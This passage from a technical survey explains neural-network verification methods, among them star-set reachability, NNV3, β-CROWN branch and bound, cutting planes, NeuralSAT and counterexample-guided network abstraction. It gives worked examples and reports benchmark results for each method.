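The exact star method was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, mainly because it ran on more cores. On the one query that Tran and colleagues also ran on a single core, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. On the hardest query, the star method ran on 90 cores for 1,481 seconds, which is up to 37 hours of processor time, compared with under two hours for Reluplex. Stars were also more than 70 times faster on average than polytopes, which is a fairer comparison because both methods had the same number of cores.

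The approximate star is more precise than zonotopes and DeepPoly, which fits the theory, since its constraints are tighter for each neuron. The running times are less informative because NNV's version of DeepPoly also solves linear programs to find the neurons' ranges, whereas the original uses substitution. DeepPoly therefore probably needs less time than the measured six seconds or so.

A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could certify around a single MNIST image of the digit 1. On a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, zonotopes and DeepPoly certified a radius of 0.0046, the approximate star 0.0048, and the exact method at least 0.0058, above which it ran out of memory. The exact method exceeded the one-hour limit on all four larger networks, which had 250 to 4,000 neurons. On the two of these with a single hidden layer, the three approximate methods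 certified the same radius.

### ImageStar and convolutional networks

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted star sets to images. An ImageStar is a star whose centre and directions are images instead of lists of numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, which is an affine operation, so the verifier can run the layer on the centre as usual and on each direction without adding the bias. This avoids writing the convolution as one huge matrix.

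Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels, requires the same choice between splitting and approximating as a ReLU. Suppose two pixels in a block have the values 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2, and the other pixels are always smaller. The exact method splits the star at α = −1, where the two values are equal. The approximate method keeps one star and represents the maximum by a new coefficient β, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

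Tran and colleagues first trained three MNIST classifiers of increasing size and darkened the brightest pixels in 100 correctly classified images. In the largest variant of this darkening, an average of 25 pixels per image could take any value from zero to 1.5% of their original brightness. The approximate ImageStar proved robustness for 71 images on the small network, 88 on the medium one and 99 on the large one. NNV's version of DeepPoly proved 65 on the small network and 38 on the medium one, and ran out of memory on the large one. NNV's version of zonotopes proved none in any setting. Other implementations of DeepPoly handle much larger networks, so NNV's implementation probably caused the memory failure.

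The second test used VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with over 100 million parameters each. Tran and colleagues used an attack to alter each of 20 photographs of bell peppers, then checked the images that lie a given percentage of the way from the original to the altered version, plus a tiny margin. The approximate method proved robustness on VGG16 for 17 of the 20 photographs at all three percentages tested, and on VGG19 for 19 or 20, depending on the percentage. DeepPoly achieved the same results.

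These proofs cover barely more than running the network on one image. Each input set is a line segment with a single coefficient, and its length is at most two ten-millionths of the distance between the original and the altered image. The small input set also explains how exact analysis could finish on such large networks. A layer of N neurons can cut a line segment into at most N + 1 pieces, compared with up to 2^N for a region with many dimensions. For one photograph, most exact runs took between one and four minutes, though one took half an hour. On VGG19, exact analysis also found an image that the network classified as a strawberry, where the approximate method returned "unknown".

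Tran and colleagues say that every verification method, including their own, scales to large networks only if the input set is small. Larger sets increase running time and memory use and loosen the bounds.

### Solving fewer linear programs

On VGG19, the verifier spent nearly all its time on the ReLU and max-pooling layers, where it needs the range of each neuron. Tran and colleagues estimate that if one linear program takes 0.01 seconds, finding the exact range of every pixel in a 224 by 224 image with 32 channels would take about 10 hours. They therefore first compute rough bounds from the coefficients' individual ranges, ignoring the constraints that link the coefficients. If these bounds show that a neuron is stable, the verifier skips the linear programs for that neuron.

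Zonotope pre-filtering gives a better estimate. The verifier carries a zonotope along with each star that encloses it, and reads the neuron's range from this zonotope by adding up absolute values. To see the difference, suppose that the example's margin is the input to another ReLU in a deeper network:

| Method | Range with constant 2.75 | Range with constant 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of the coefficients alone | −1.25 to 3.75 | −1.75 to 3.25 |
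| Zonotope | 0.25 to 3.75 | −0.25 to 3.25 |
| Linear programs on the approximate star | 0.75 to 3.25 | 0.25 to 2.75 |

With a constant of 2.75, the zonotope proves that the neuron is always on, so the verifier needs no linear program, but with 2.25 only the linear programs can prove it. Pre-filtering does not loosen the result, because the verifier still solves the linear programs for every neuron that the zonotope leaves undecided.

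A relaxed star skips some of those linear programs too. In NNV, the user sets the share of undecided neurons that keep their estimated ranges, and the tool solves linear programs for the others, which can be chosen, for example, because they have the widest ranges. If NNV skipped the neuron with constant 2.25, it would treat that neuron as unstable and add an unnecessary triangle. The result is looser but still sound. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set, and that a relaxation of zero gives the approximate star.

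Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compare the three options with a limit of 900 seconds per query. Each cell gives the number of properties proved and the mean time, which leaves out the timeouts:

| Method | ACAS Xu property 3 (20 queries) | ACAS Xu property 4 (20 queries) | Reinforcement-learning networks (50 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 8 (58 s) | 9 (84 s) | 32 (5.4 s) |
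| Approximate star | 10 (0.69 s) | 9 (0.90 s) | 32 (0.14 s) |
| Relaxed star, 50% | 1 (0.30 s) | 1 (0.30 s) | 32 (0.08 s) |

Relaxing half the neurons saved less than a second per query on ACAS Xu and lost almost all the proofs, but it lost none on the reinforcement-learning networks. On property 3, the approximate star proved more queries than the exact method, which timed out on nine of them.

It therefore makes sense to try the faster methods first. In the description of NNV that Ladner and colleagues reproduce for the 2026 competition, the tool first runs simulations to look for a counterexample. It then typically tries a relaxed star, an approximate star with zonotope pre-filtering, and exact analysis, in that order, stopping when one of them proves the property or time runs out. Another star-based competitor, nnenum, also combines several levels of approximation with exact analysis.

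### NNV3: stars for videos, graphs and weights

NNV3, the latest version of the toolbox, uses the same definition of a star for several kinds of data. The centre and directions can be any arrays of numbers of the same shape, and linear inequalities constrain the coefficients. To support a new kind of data, a developer chooses the array shape and writes rules for the new layers, and the rest of the code stays the same.

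VolumeStar applies this to videos and three-dimensional medical scans. For a video, the centre is the original clip and each direction is one way the clip may change. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. The method proved robustness for seven of ten videos at each of three perturbation sizes, up to 3/255 per pixel, in under 40 seconds per video on average. The result for the other three was unknown. More frames or larger images require more directions, which take more memory and time.

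GraphStar covers graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. In a power grid, the nodes are generators, loads and other equipment, and the edges are transmission lines. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses one star for the uncertain values at the nodes and another for those on the edges. Adding up the neighbours' values is a linear operation, so stars represent it exactly, and only the ReLUs need an approximation. GraphStar gave tighter guarantees than CORA on two biological benchmarks.

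However, the method as described uses a single coefficient for each type of node value, so that value changes at all nodes together. A full L-infinity ball would need a separate coefficient for each value at each node, so that every node could vary independently. If the software follows this description, its guarantees cover only the joint changes.

### ModelStar and uncertain weights

ModelStar lets the network's weights vary, either for a fixed input or together with the input. Weights can change when developers store them with fewer digits to save memory, or when hardware faults alter them. For a fixed input, a layer's output is linear in its weights, so each uncertain weight adds one direction to the star.

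In the example network, the input (1, 0) gives h1 = h2 = h3 = 1 and a margin of 0.5. If each of the three weights in the last layer may change by up to 0.1, the margin becomes

m = 0.5 + 0.1γ1 + 0.1γ2 + 0.1γ3,

with each γ between −1 and 1. It ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the answer stays the same. This result is exact. If the inputs or an earlier layer's weights vary as well, the margin contains products of uncertain numbers, which a star can only enclose approximately.

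Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. They changed the weights of one layer at a time, with limits from 0.05% to 0.4% of that layer's weight range. The 0.2% limit corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit weights. With this limit in the fourth layer, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 test images keep their correct class, while Certificated-Robust, an earlier method, proved this for 13. Neither method could decide the remaining images.

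The test does not show that an 8-bit version of the classifier would be safe, because rounding would change all the layers at once. ModelStar can analyse changes in several layers, but doing so greatly increases the number of coefficients and the time spent on linear programs, as does analysing a single very wide layer. It also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, whereas an 8-bit network may use integer arithmetic.

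### Current limits of NNV3

NNV3 does not yet support attention, the operation at the core of transformers, or networks that generate their output step by step. Tumlin and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility and acknowledge that specialised tools may do better on particular benchmarks. On OVAL21, a set of convolutional image classifiers, the approximate star method found counterexamples for 10 of 30 queries but proved none of the other 20. NNV3 also has a conformal mode for networks too large for star sets, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

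The star-based methods run on ordinary processors, and in the 2026 competition NNV used a graphics processor only for its conformal mode. NNV's research group has begun moving the toolbox from MATLAB to Python. The new version, n2v, works directly with PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, and solves linear programs in batches. It first entered the competition in 2026 and came eighth, three places behind NNV.

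## Splitting cases until the bounds decide

An incomplete verifier such as α-CROWN or the approximate star returns "unknown" when its lower bound on the margin is too low to prove robustness. Branch and bound makes the verifier complete by splitting the query into cases and bounding each one separately. Each case covers fewer inputs and usually has fewer unstable neurons, so the relaxation is tighter.

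### The loop and the example

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the network is robust.
2. Otherwise, pick an undecided case and split it into two cases that together cover it.
3. Bound each of the two, and close it if its bound is positive.
4. Repeat until no case is open, which proves the property, or until some input has a margin of zero or less, which refutes it.

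On the example network, the triangle relaxation gives these bounds:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | split h1 |
| h1 on | −0.5 | split h2 |
| h1 off | 0 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0.5 | closed |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.5 | closed |
| h1 off, h2 on | 0.5 | closed |
| h1 off, h2 off | 1.5 | closed |

The bound of 0 is not enough, because the margin must be above zero. Computing seven bounds proves the network robust without splitting h3. For instance, if h1 and h2 are both on, the margin is 1.5 − 2x1 + h3, and the triangle's constraint h3 ≥ x1 keeps it at or above 0.5.

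The order of the splits matters. If the verifier splits h3 first and keeps the old ranges of −2 to 2 for the inputs of h1 and h2, both cases have a bound of −0.5, so the split does not improve the bound. Verifiers therefore estimate in advance how much each split would raise the bound. The BaBSR heuristic quickly estimates this for every unstable neuron. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the best estimates, computes bounds for the cases that splitting each one would produce, and chooses the neuron with the largest improvement.

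### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also halve the range of an input. In the example, it might cut the square at x1 = 0 and recompute every neuron's range. The left half has a bound of 1/6, so it is verified, but the right half has a bound of −1/6. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives two squares with a bound of 0 each. Cutting both of these at x1 = 0.5 gives four rectangles with bounds of 1/6 or 1/3, which completes the proof. Input splitting takes nine bounds and ends with five boxes, compared with seven bounds and four cases for neuron splitting.

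Input splitting turns a box into smaller boxes, so the verifier can use its bounding method unchanged. Narrowing an input also narrows the ranges of many neurons in every layer. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The worst case for neuron splitting depends instead on the number of unstable neurons, which may be small even for an image.

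Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, and neuron splitting suits those with many. According to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

A network has only finitely many on/off patterns, so neuron splitting must finish if the bounding method is exact once all neurons are fixed and detects cases that contain no input. With input splitting, the bounds approach the true minimum as the boxes shrink, so it eventually proves the property if that minimum is above zero. If the minimum is below zero, testing a point in every box eventually finds a counterexample. If it is exactly zero, input splitting may go on forever. These results assume exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

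### β-CROWN: split constraints without a linear program

A linear-programming solver handles a neuron split easily, because "h3 is off" only adds the constraint x1 ≤ 0, but it is slow on large networks and hard to run on a GPU. CROWN's substitution is fast, but its last step minimises a linear function over the whole input box, including inputs the split excludes. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving each split constraint a multiplier, β.

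Take the case "h3 off" in the example and keep the old ranges for the other two neurons. Substitution gives m ≥ −0.5 − x1. Minimising this over the whole square gives −1.5, at x1 = 1, although the case only contains inputs with x1 ≤ 0. β-CROWN adds the term βx1 to the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0:

m ≥ −0.5 − x1 + βx1 = −0.5 − (1 − β)x1.

This is still a valid lower bound, since βx1 is never positive for inputs in this case. With β = 1, the x1 terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.5, the value that a linear program with the constraint x1 ≤ 0 would find. For an "on" split, the verifier subtracts the term instead of adding it. If the split neuron is in a later layer, the verifier includes the term when the substitution reaches that layer, then substitutes back to the inputs as usual.

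The same device tightens the ranges of other neurons. When x1 ≤ 0, a1 = x1 + x2 is at most x1 + x2 − x1 = x2, so its upper limit falls from 2 to 1. The upper limit of a2 falls in the same way. With these ranges, the upper lines for h1 and h2 become (a1 + 2)/3 and (a2 + 2)/3, and the bound on the margin becomes

m ≥ 1/6 − (2/3)x1 + βx1.

Setting β = 2/3 gives 1/6, which closes the case. A linear program with the old ranges would have left it open at −0.5.

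β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, together with the slopes α, and every setting with β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β match the linear program with split constraints when both use the same ranges.

They also prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete, whereas plain CROWN with splitting is not, because it cannot detect contradictory splits. Suppose the splits require x1 ≥ 2, which no input in the square satisfies. β-CROWN subtracts β(x1 − 2) from the bound. Since x1 − 2 is at most −1 on the square, this raises the bound by at least β, so a large enough β closes the case.

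The following results are for 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. The averages count each timeout as an hour:

| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver (with BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
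| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The linear-programming method explored fewer than one branch every two seconds, while β-CROWN with FSB explored about 1,800 per second. Changing only the heuristic from BaBSR to FSB halved β-CROWN's average time. The comparison between bounding methods is less controlled, because Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from publications by those methods' developers.

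The search can also stop early, which gives an incomplete verifier. The lowest bound among all cases is a sound bound for the whole region, and it improves as the search continues. This approach can outperform tighter relaxations. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DeepPoly proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 test images, and PRIMA, which uses joint constraints on several neurons, for 59.8%. β-CROWN proved it for 72.7% and averaged 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. The convex relaxation barrier still limits the bound in each case, but β-CROWN can examine so many cases that this matters less.

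### Cutting planes: tightening every case at once

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any values the real network can produce. The earlier joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1, which was enough to prove the example network robust without splitting, is a cut. Like a split constraint, a cut can enter the bound through a multiplier, so using it does not require solving a linear program.

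Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended β-CROWN to accept any linear cut. In their method, GCP-CROWN, a cut can combine neurons from different layers and include the mixed-integer encoding's variables d, which are 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off. They had noticed that fast verifiers timed out on some queries that a general mixed-integer solver settled quickly, sometimes with no splitting, and traced the difference to the solver's cuts.

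GCP-CROWN runs such a solver on the CPU with its own splitting switched off, so that it only produces cuts. Meanwhile, branch and bound runs on the GPU and picks up new cuts as they arrive. The solver derives the cuts for the unsplit query, so they hold in every case. GCP-CROWN handles the easiest cases first, which gives the solver time to find stronger cuts for the harder ones. If no cuts arrive, the method reduces to β-CROWN.

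On the network in the table above, cuts reduced the average time from 118 seconds to 4 and the average number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581. GCP-CROWN also solved all 200 queries on the two other networks of the same benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder OVAL21 benchmark, the best tools of the 2021 competition proved 11 of the 27 properties that an attack could not refute, and GCP-CROWN proved about twice as many.

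### BICCOS: cuts from closed cases

Mixed-integer solvers may not find cuts in time on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) obtains cuts from the search instead. Its method, BICCOS, turns each closed case into a constraint that excludes that case's combination of splits. These cuts can exclude real inputs, but only those already known to have positive margins.

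Suppose the search on the example splits on h3 first and later closes the case "h3 on, h1 off, h2 off". The corresponding cut, d3 − d1 − d2 ≤ 0, rules out exactly d3 = 1 and d1 = d2 = 0. By itself, this cut doesn't help the rest of the search. In the half where h3 is off, for example, d3 is 0 and the cut always holds. In general, every other open case contradicts at least one split of the closed case, so it already satisfies the cut.

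BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping splits that contributed little to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones are enough. Here "h1 off, h2 off" still gives a bound of 1.5 without h3, so the cut becomes d1 + d2 ≥ 1. The shorter cut is useful in the other half too, because it forces h2 on whenever h1 is off. It is the learned clause "h1 is on or h2 is on" from the exact solvers, written as an inequality. In this form it also constrains values of d between 0 and 1, so it can tighten a relaxation before the search has split either neuron.

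Shorter cuts exclude more cases, and the shortest cuts come from cases near the top of the search tree. BICCOS therefore works through the tree level by level instead of following one branch to the bottom. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees with different split orders. A cut from any of these trees is valid in all the others. After a short time, BICCOS keeps the most expanded tree and discards the rest.

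Zhou and colleagues compare the three methods, with β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN rerun for the purpose:

| Properties proved | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

Solver cuts helped on the small OVAL networks but not on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have millions of parameters. BICCOS improved results on those larger networks by about 4 to 5%. It gained more on one convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, raising the share of images proven robust from 49% with GCP-CROWN to 54.5%.

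α,β-CROWN includes all three methods. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes already proven parts of a case and tightens neuron ranges for both input and neuron splitting. They say that it more than halved the running time on one class of control problems.

### GenBaB: functions without a natural split point

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear pieces, but a sigmoid or a product of two variables has no such point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to these functions with a framework called GenBaB. It finds good split points for each function in advance and stores them in a lookup table. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the improvement from the linear bounds it already has, which takes little computation. GenBaB can also verify calculations that are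 not purely neural networks, such as optimal power flow in alternating-current grids.

Splitting a curved function reduces the relaxation error but does not eliminate it. For x², the largest gap between the curve and the straight line joining its end points is a quarter of the squared width of the range. Halving the range divides the gap by four, so no finite number of splits brings it to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that completeness is hard to guarantee for functions that are not piecewise linear.

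### NeuralSAT: clause learning with linear bounds

Plain branch and bound keeps no record of why it closed a case. SMT solvers reuse the reasons earlier cases failed, but the early ones did arithmetic slowly. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which combines the strengths of both. NeuralSAT is built on DPLL(T), the standard architecture of SMT solvers. Its theory solver, the part that does the arithmetic, uses linear programming and the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN.

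On the example, with the triangle bounds from the first table, a run could go as follows:

1. The bound of −0.5 does not exclude a violation, so NeuralSAT decides to try "h1 off". The bound is 0, which is still not enough, so it adds "h2 off".
2. The bound is now 1.5, so no violation is possible. NeuralSAT learns the clause "h1 is on or h2 is on" and takes back the second decision.
3. Since h1 is off, the clause forces h2 on. The bound is 0.5, so "h1 off" is impossible altogether. NeuralSAT learns "h1 is on" and takes back the first decision.
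4. With h1 on, it tries "h2 off", finds a bound of 0.5 and learns "h2 is on".
5. With h1 and h2 both on, the bounds show that h3 must be on too. The margin is at least 0.5, no decision remains to take back, and the property is proved.

This run needs the same seven bounds as before. In larger searches, a clause learned early can save work by ruling out cases elsewhere. NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 cases or 50 seconds, splitting in a different order but keeping the clauses it has learned.

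| Component | Reluplex | Branch and bound with β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Simplex with ReLU repairs | Linear bounds on a GPU | Linear programming and linear bounds |
| When it splits a neuron | After five failed repairs | Whenever the bound does not decide | Whenever the bound does not decide |
| How it settles other neurons | Bounds derived from the tableau | Recomputed ranges | Recomputed ranges and learned clauses |
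| What it keeps from a closed case | Only how far to backtrack | Nothing, unless BICCOS adds a cut | A clause |
| Restarts | No | No | Yes, keeping the clauses |

Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex lost much of the benefit of SMT search by moving the choice between "on" and "off" into the arithmetic procedure, where clause learning could not use it. To test their own design, NeuralSAT, they built 60 hard queries on CIFAR-10 networks. It proved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment shows the value of adding restarts to clause learning but does not isolate the effect of clause learning itself.

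Comparisons with other tools do not isolate the effect of clause learning either. Across five benchmarks with 453 provable queries, NeuralSAT proved 411, while the 2022 version of Marabou, which could not run on the larger networks, proved 126. NeuralSAT's much faster bound computation could explain much of the difference. α,β-CROWN, which had similar bounds and no clause learning, proved 452, but its developers had tuned about ten parameters per benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes VeriStable, a later tool that builds on NeuralSAT's architecture.

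### Where SMT methods fit

SMT methods now have three roles in network verification. First, Reluplex and Marabou provide an exact baseline for small networks, but their arithmetic is too slow for large image classifiers.

They also supply a search architecture for faster bounding methods. NeuralSAT adopts the whole architecture and came fourth in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues. BICCOS adopts only the idea of reusing closed cases, which it turns into cuts for the competition's winner to use. SMT search and branch and bound both split on the signs of neurons, so a developer can combine SMT clauses with the bounds from branch and bound.

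Other methods also use SMT solvers as a back end. A method that replaces a large network with a smaller one still has to decide the query on the smaller network, which an exact solver can do. Marabou's refinement loop for the sigmoid uses its solver in a similar way.

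## Counterexample-guided refinement of a smaller network

Exact solvers slow down as networks grow. To reduce the work, a verifier can give the solver a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays below the forbidden level, so does the original's. If it doesn't, the simplification alone may be the cause, in which case the verifier has to make the smaller network more precise.

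### The loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) organises this process. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed it for programs and hardware designs with too many states to search directly:

1. Build a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.
2. Check the property on this model. If it holds there, it also holds for the real system, and the search ends.
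3. Otherwise, try the counterexample on the real system. If it violates the property there too, the property is false, and the search ends.
4. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Use it to find a part of the model that is too coarse, make that part more precise and return to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues tested the method on designs including a Fujitsu circuit with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells). For a neural network, step 3 only requires running the network on one input.

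Pulina and Tacchella (2010) introduced abstraction and refinement to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the starting point of the field. Their network had a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from six joint angles. They replaced the sigmoid with a staircase of boxes of width p. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so boxes of height p/4 are enough to cover the curve. Whenever a solver returned a spurious counterexample, they divided p by a fixed factor and tried again.

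All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, yet the network could predict positions more than 0.55 metres away. Finding that violation took 12 rounds and about 7 seconds. Proving a limit of 0.575 metres took 11 rounds, while proving a limit of 0.6 metres took one. Pulina and Tacchella described their refinement as "triggered" by counterexamples, because it shrinks all the boxes regardless of which counterexample the solver found. They also added spurious counterexamples to the training data and found that the retrained networks were safer. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) wrote in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* that this method handled networks of a few dozen neurons.

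### Simplifying the network or the analysis

Pulina and Tacchella kept every neuron and simplified only the description of what each one computes. Boxes, zonotopes and star sets also work this way, and counterexamples can guide their refinement too. Elboher and colleagues instead simplified the network. Their method produces another ReLU network with fewer neurons and different weights, which any existing solver can check without modification. The refinement loop is sound and complete if the solver is.

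They assume a single output y and a property that y must not exceed a constant. The example network fits this form if y = h1 + h2 − h3. The margin is then m = 1.5 − y, so a violation means y is at least 1.5. The true maximum of y is 1.

### Classifying neurons by their effect on the output

A merged neuron cannot match both of the neurons it replaces, so it has to err in the direction that raises y. To find that direction, Elboher and colleagues work backwards from the output and give every hidden neuron two labels:

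- A neuron is *inc* if increasing its value can only raise y or leave it unchanged, and *dec* if decreasing its value has this effect.
- It is *pos* if all its outgoing weights are positive, and *neg* if they are all negative.

Many neurons fit none of these classes at first. A neuron might have outgoing weights of 2 to one inc neuron, −1 to another, and 4 to a dec neuron. The method replaces such a neuron with three copies that keep the same incoming weights but divide the outgoing ones. The copy with weight 2 is pos and inc, the copy with weight 4 is pos and dec, and the copy with weight −1 is neg and dec. The network still computes the same function but may have up to four times as many hidden neurons, so an ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 to as many as 1,200.

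### Merging two neurons

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and have the same two labels. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are inc and the smaller if they are dec. Constants follow the same rule, since a constant acts like a weight on an input that always equals 1. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original ones. Merging as many neurons as possible leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

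The proof that merging two inc neurons never lowers y has three steps:

1. Let u be any value arriving from the previous layer, and let w and w′ be the weights the two neurons give it. If u ≥ 0, then max(w, w′) × u is at least as large as both w × u and w′ × u. Adding up all the connections shows that the merged neuron's input is at least that of either original neuron. The ReLU preserves this order, so the merged neuron's value t is at least as large as both original values.
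2. Because the outgoing weights are sums, the next layer receives exactly what it would receive if both original neurons had the value t.
3. Both neurons are inc, so raising first one and then the other to t cannot lower y.

For dec neurons, the smaller weights make t at most as large as either value, and lowering a dec neuron cannot lower y. Repeating the argument for each merge covers any number of merges. If a solver produces a checkable proof for the merged network, evidence that the merging was correct is also needed.

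Only step 1 needs non-negative values. The condition holds from the second hidden layer onwards because every input to those layers comes from a ReLU. The first hidden layer takes the network's inputs, which can be negative, and a negative input reverses the inequality. Elboher and colleagues mention the condition only in an example whose inputs come from earlier ReLUs. If the network's inputs have known lower limits, shifting them to start at zero solves the problem.

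### One round on the example network

Let z1 = x1 + 1 and z2 = x2 + 1, so that both lie between 0 and 2. The network becomes:

- h1 = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 2)
- h2 = ReLU(z1 − z2)
- h3 = ReLU(z1 − 1)
- y = h1 + h2 − h3

Here h1 and h2 are pos and inc, while h3 is neg and dec, so only h1 and h2 can merge. Their weights on z1 are both 1. Their weights on z2 are 1 and −1, of which the larger is 1, and the larger of their constants, −2 and 0, is 0. The merged neuron is therefore ReLU(z1 + z2), with an outgoing weight of 2, and the smaller network computes

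2 ReLU(z1 + z2) − ReLU(z1 − 1).

Its maximum is 7, at z = (2, 2), which corresponds to x = (1, 1). At that input the original network has h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and h3 = 1, so y is 1 and the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, and the solver then proves that y never exceeds 1, so the loop takes two queries where querying the original network directly would have taken one.

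Without the shift, the same rule would give 2 ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), which is −1 at (1, −1), where the real y is 1. This merged network never exceeds 0 on the part of the square where x2 is at most −0.5, so a solver using it would produce a false proof that y stays below 0.5 there.

### Which neurons to merge and split

Elboher and colleagues tried two ways of building the initial smaller network. The first merges as many neurons as possible. The second selects sample inputs, then merges neurons one pair at a time until the smaller network violates the property on one of those inputs. At each step, it merges the pair whose incoming weights are closest, measured by the largest difference on any connection.

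To refine the merged network, the method compares it with the original on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, it multiplies the error in the neuron's value by the error in each incoming weight, and splits off the neuron with the largest product. In one example, three neurons with values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with value 4. Their largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the method splits off the first neuron. Eliminating the counterexample may take several splits.

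They used Marabou as the solver and tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Merging as far as possible almost always beat stopping early, so they used it for the main comparison:

| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
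| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final network (originally 310) | 385 | 104 |

The sizes include input and output neurons. The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, so they leave out the robustness queries on which merging led to a timeout. On the robustness queries, merging was very fast when it worked but solved 88 fewer overall.

### Freezing neurons as well as merging them

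Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) reduced the initial growth of the network in *Abstraction and Refinement*. The proof above uses only the inc and dec labels, so their tool, NARv, drops the other two. The neuron with outgoing weights 2, 4 and −1 then needs two copies instead of three, and the network at most doubles in size.

NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing an inc neuron with its upper bound or a dec neuron with its lower bound. The neuron becomes a constant, which NARv adds to the constants of the next layer. Freezing does not require non-negative inputs. On the example, every way of removing one neuron still fails, but by very different amounts:

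| Network | Highest y | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 merged | 7 | −5.5 |
| h1 frozen at 2 | 3 | −1.5 |
| h3 frozen at 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Original | 1 | 0.5 |

NARv first simplifies the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint, so it would start with h3. It then compares the estimated loss from freezing that neuron with the loss from each possible merge, but h3 has no other dec neuron to merge with.

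These steps cannot be reversed in just any order, because the order of merges in neighbouring layers affects the resulting weights. Suppose that neurons A and B both feed C and D, with weights 1 and 4 into C and 4 and 1 into D. Merging A with B first gives C and D a weight of 5 each, so merging C with D then leaves a weight of 5. Merging C with D first gives weights of 4 and 4, which add up to 8 when A and B merge. NARv therefore records the dependencies between steps and reverses a step only if no remaining step depends on it. Without this restriction, refinement might produce a network that no longer bounds the original.

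Liu, Xing and colleagues tested NARv with Marabou on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They checked 25 queries at each radius, with a limit of ten hours per query:

| Radius | Marabou alone: solved (average time) | NARv with Marabou: solved (average time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) |
| 0.03 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) |
| 0.04 | 15 (17,063 s) | 25 (2,458 s) |
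| 0.05 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) |

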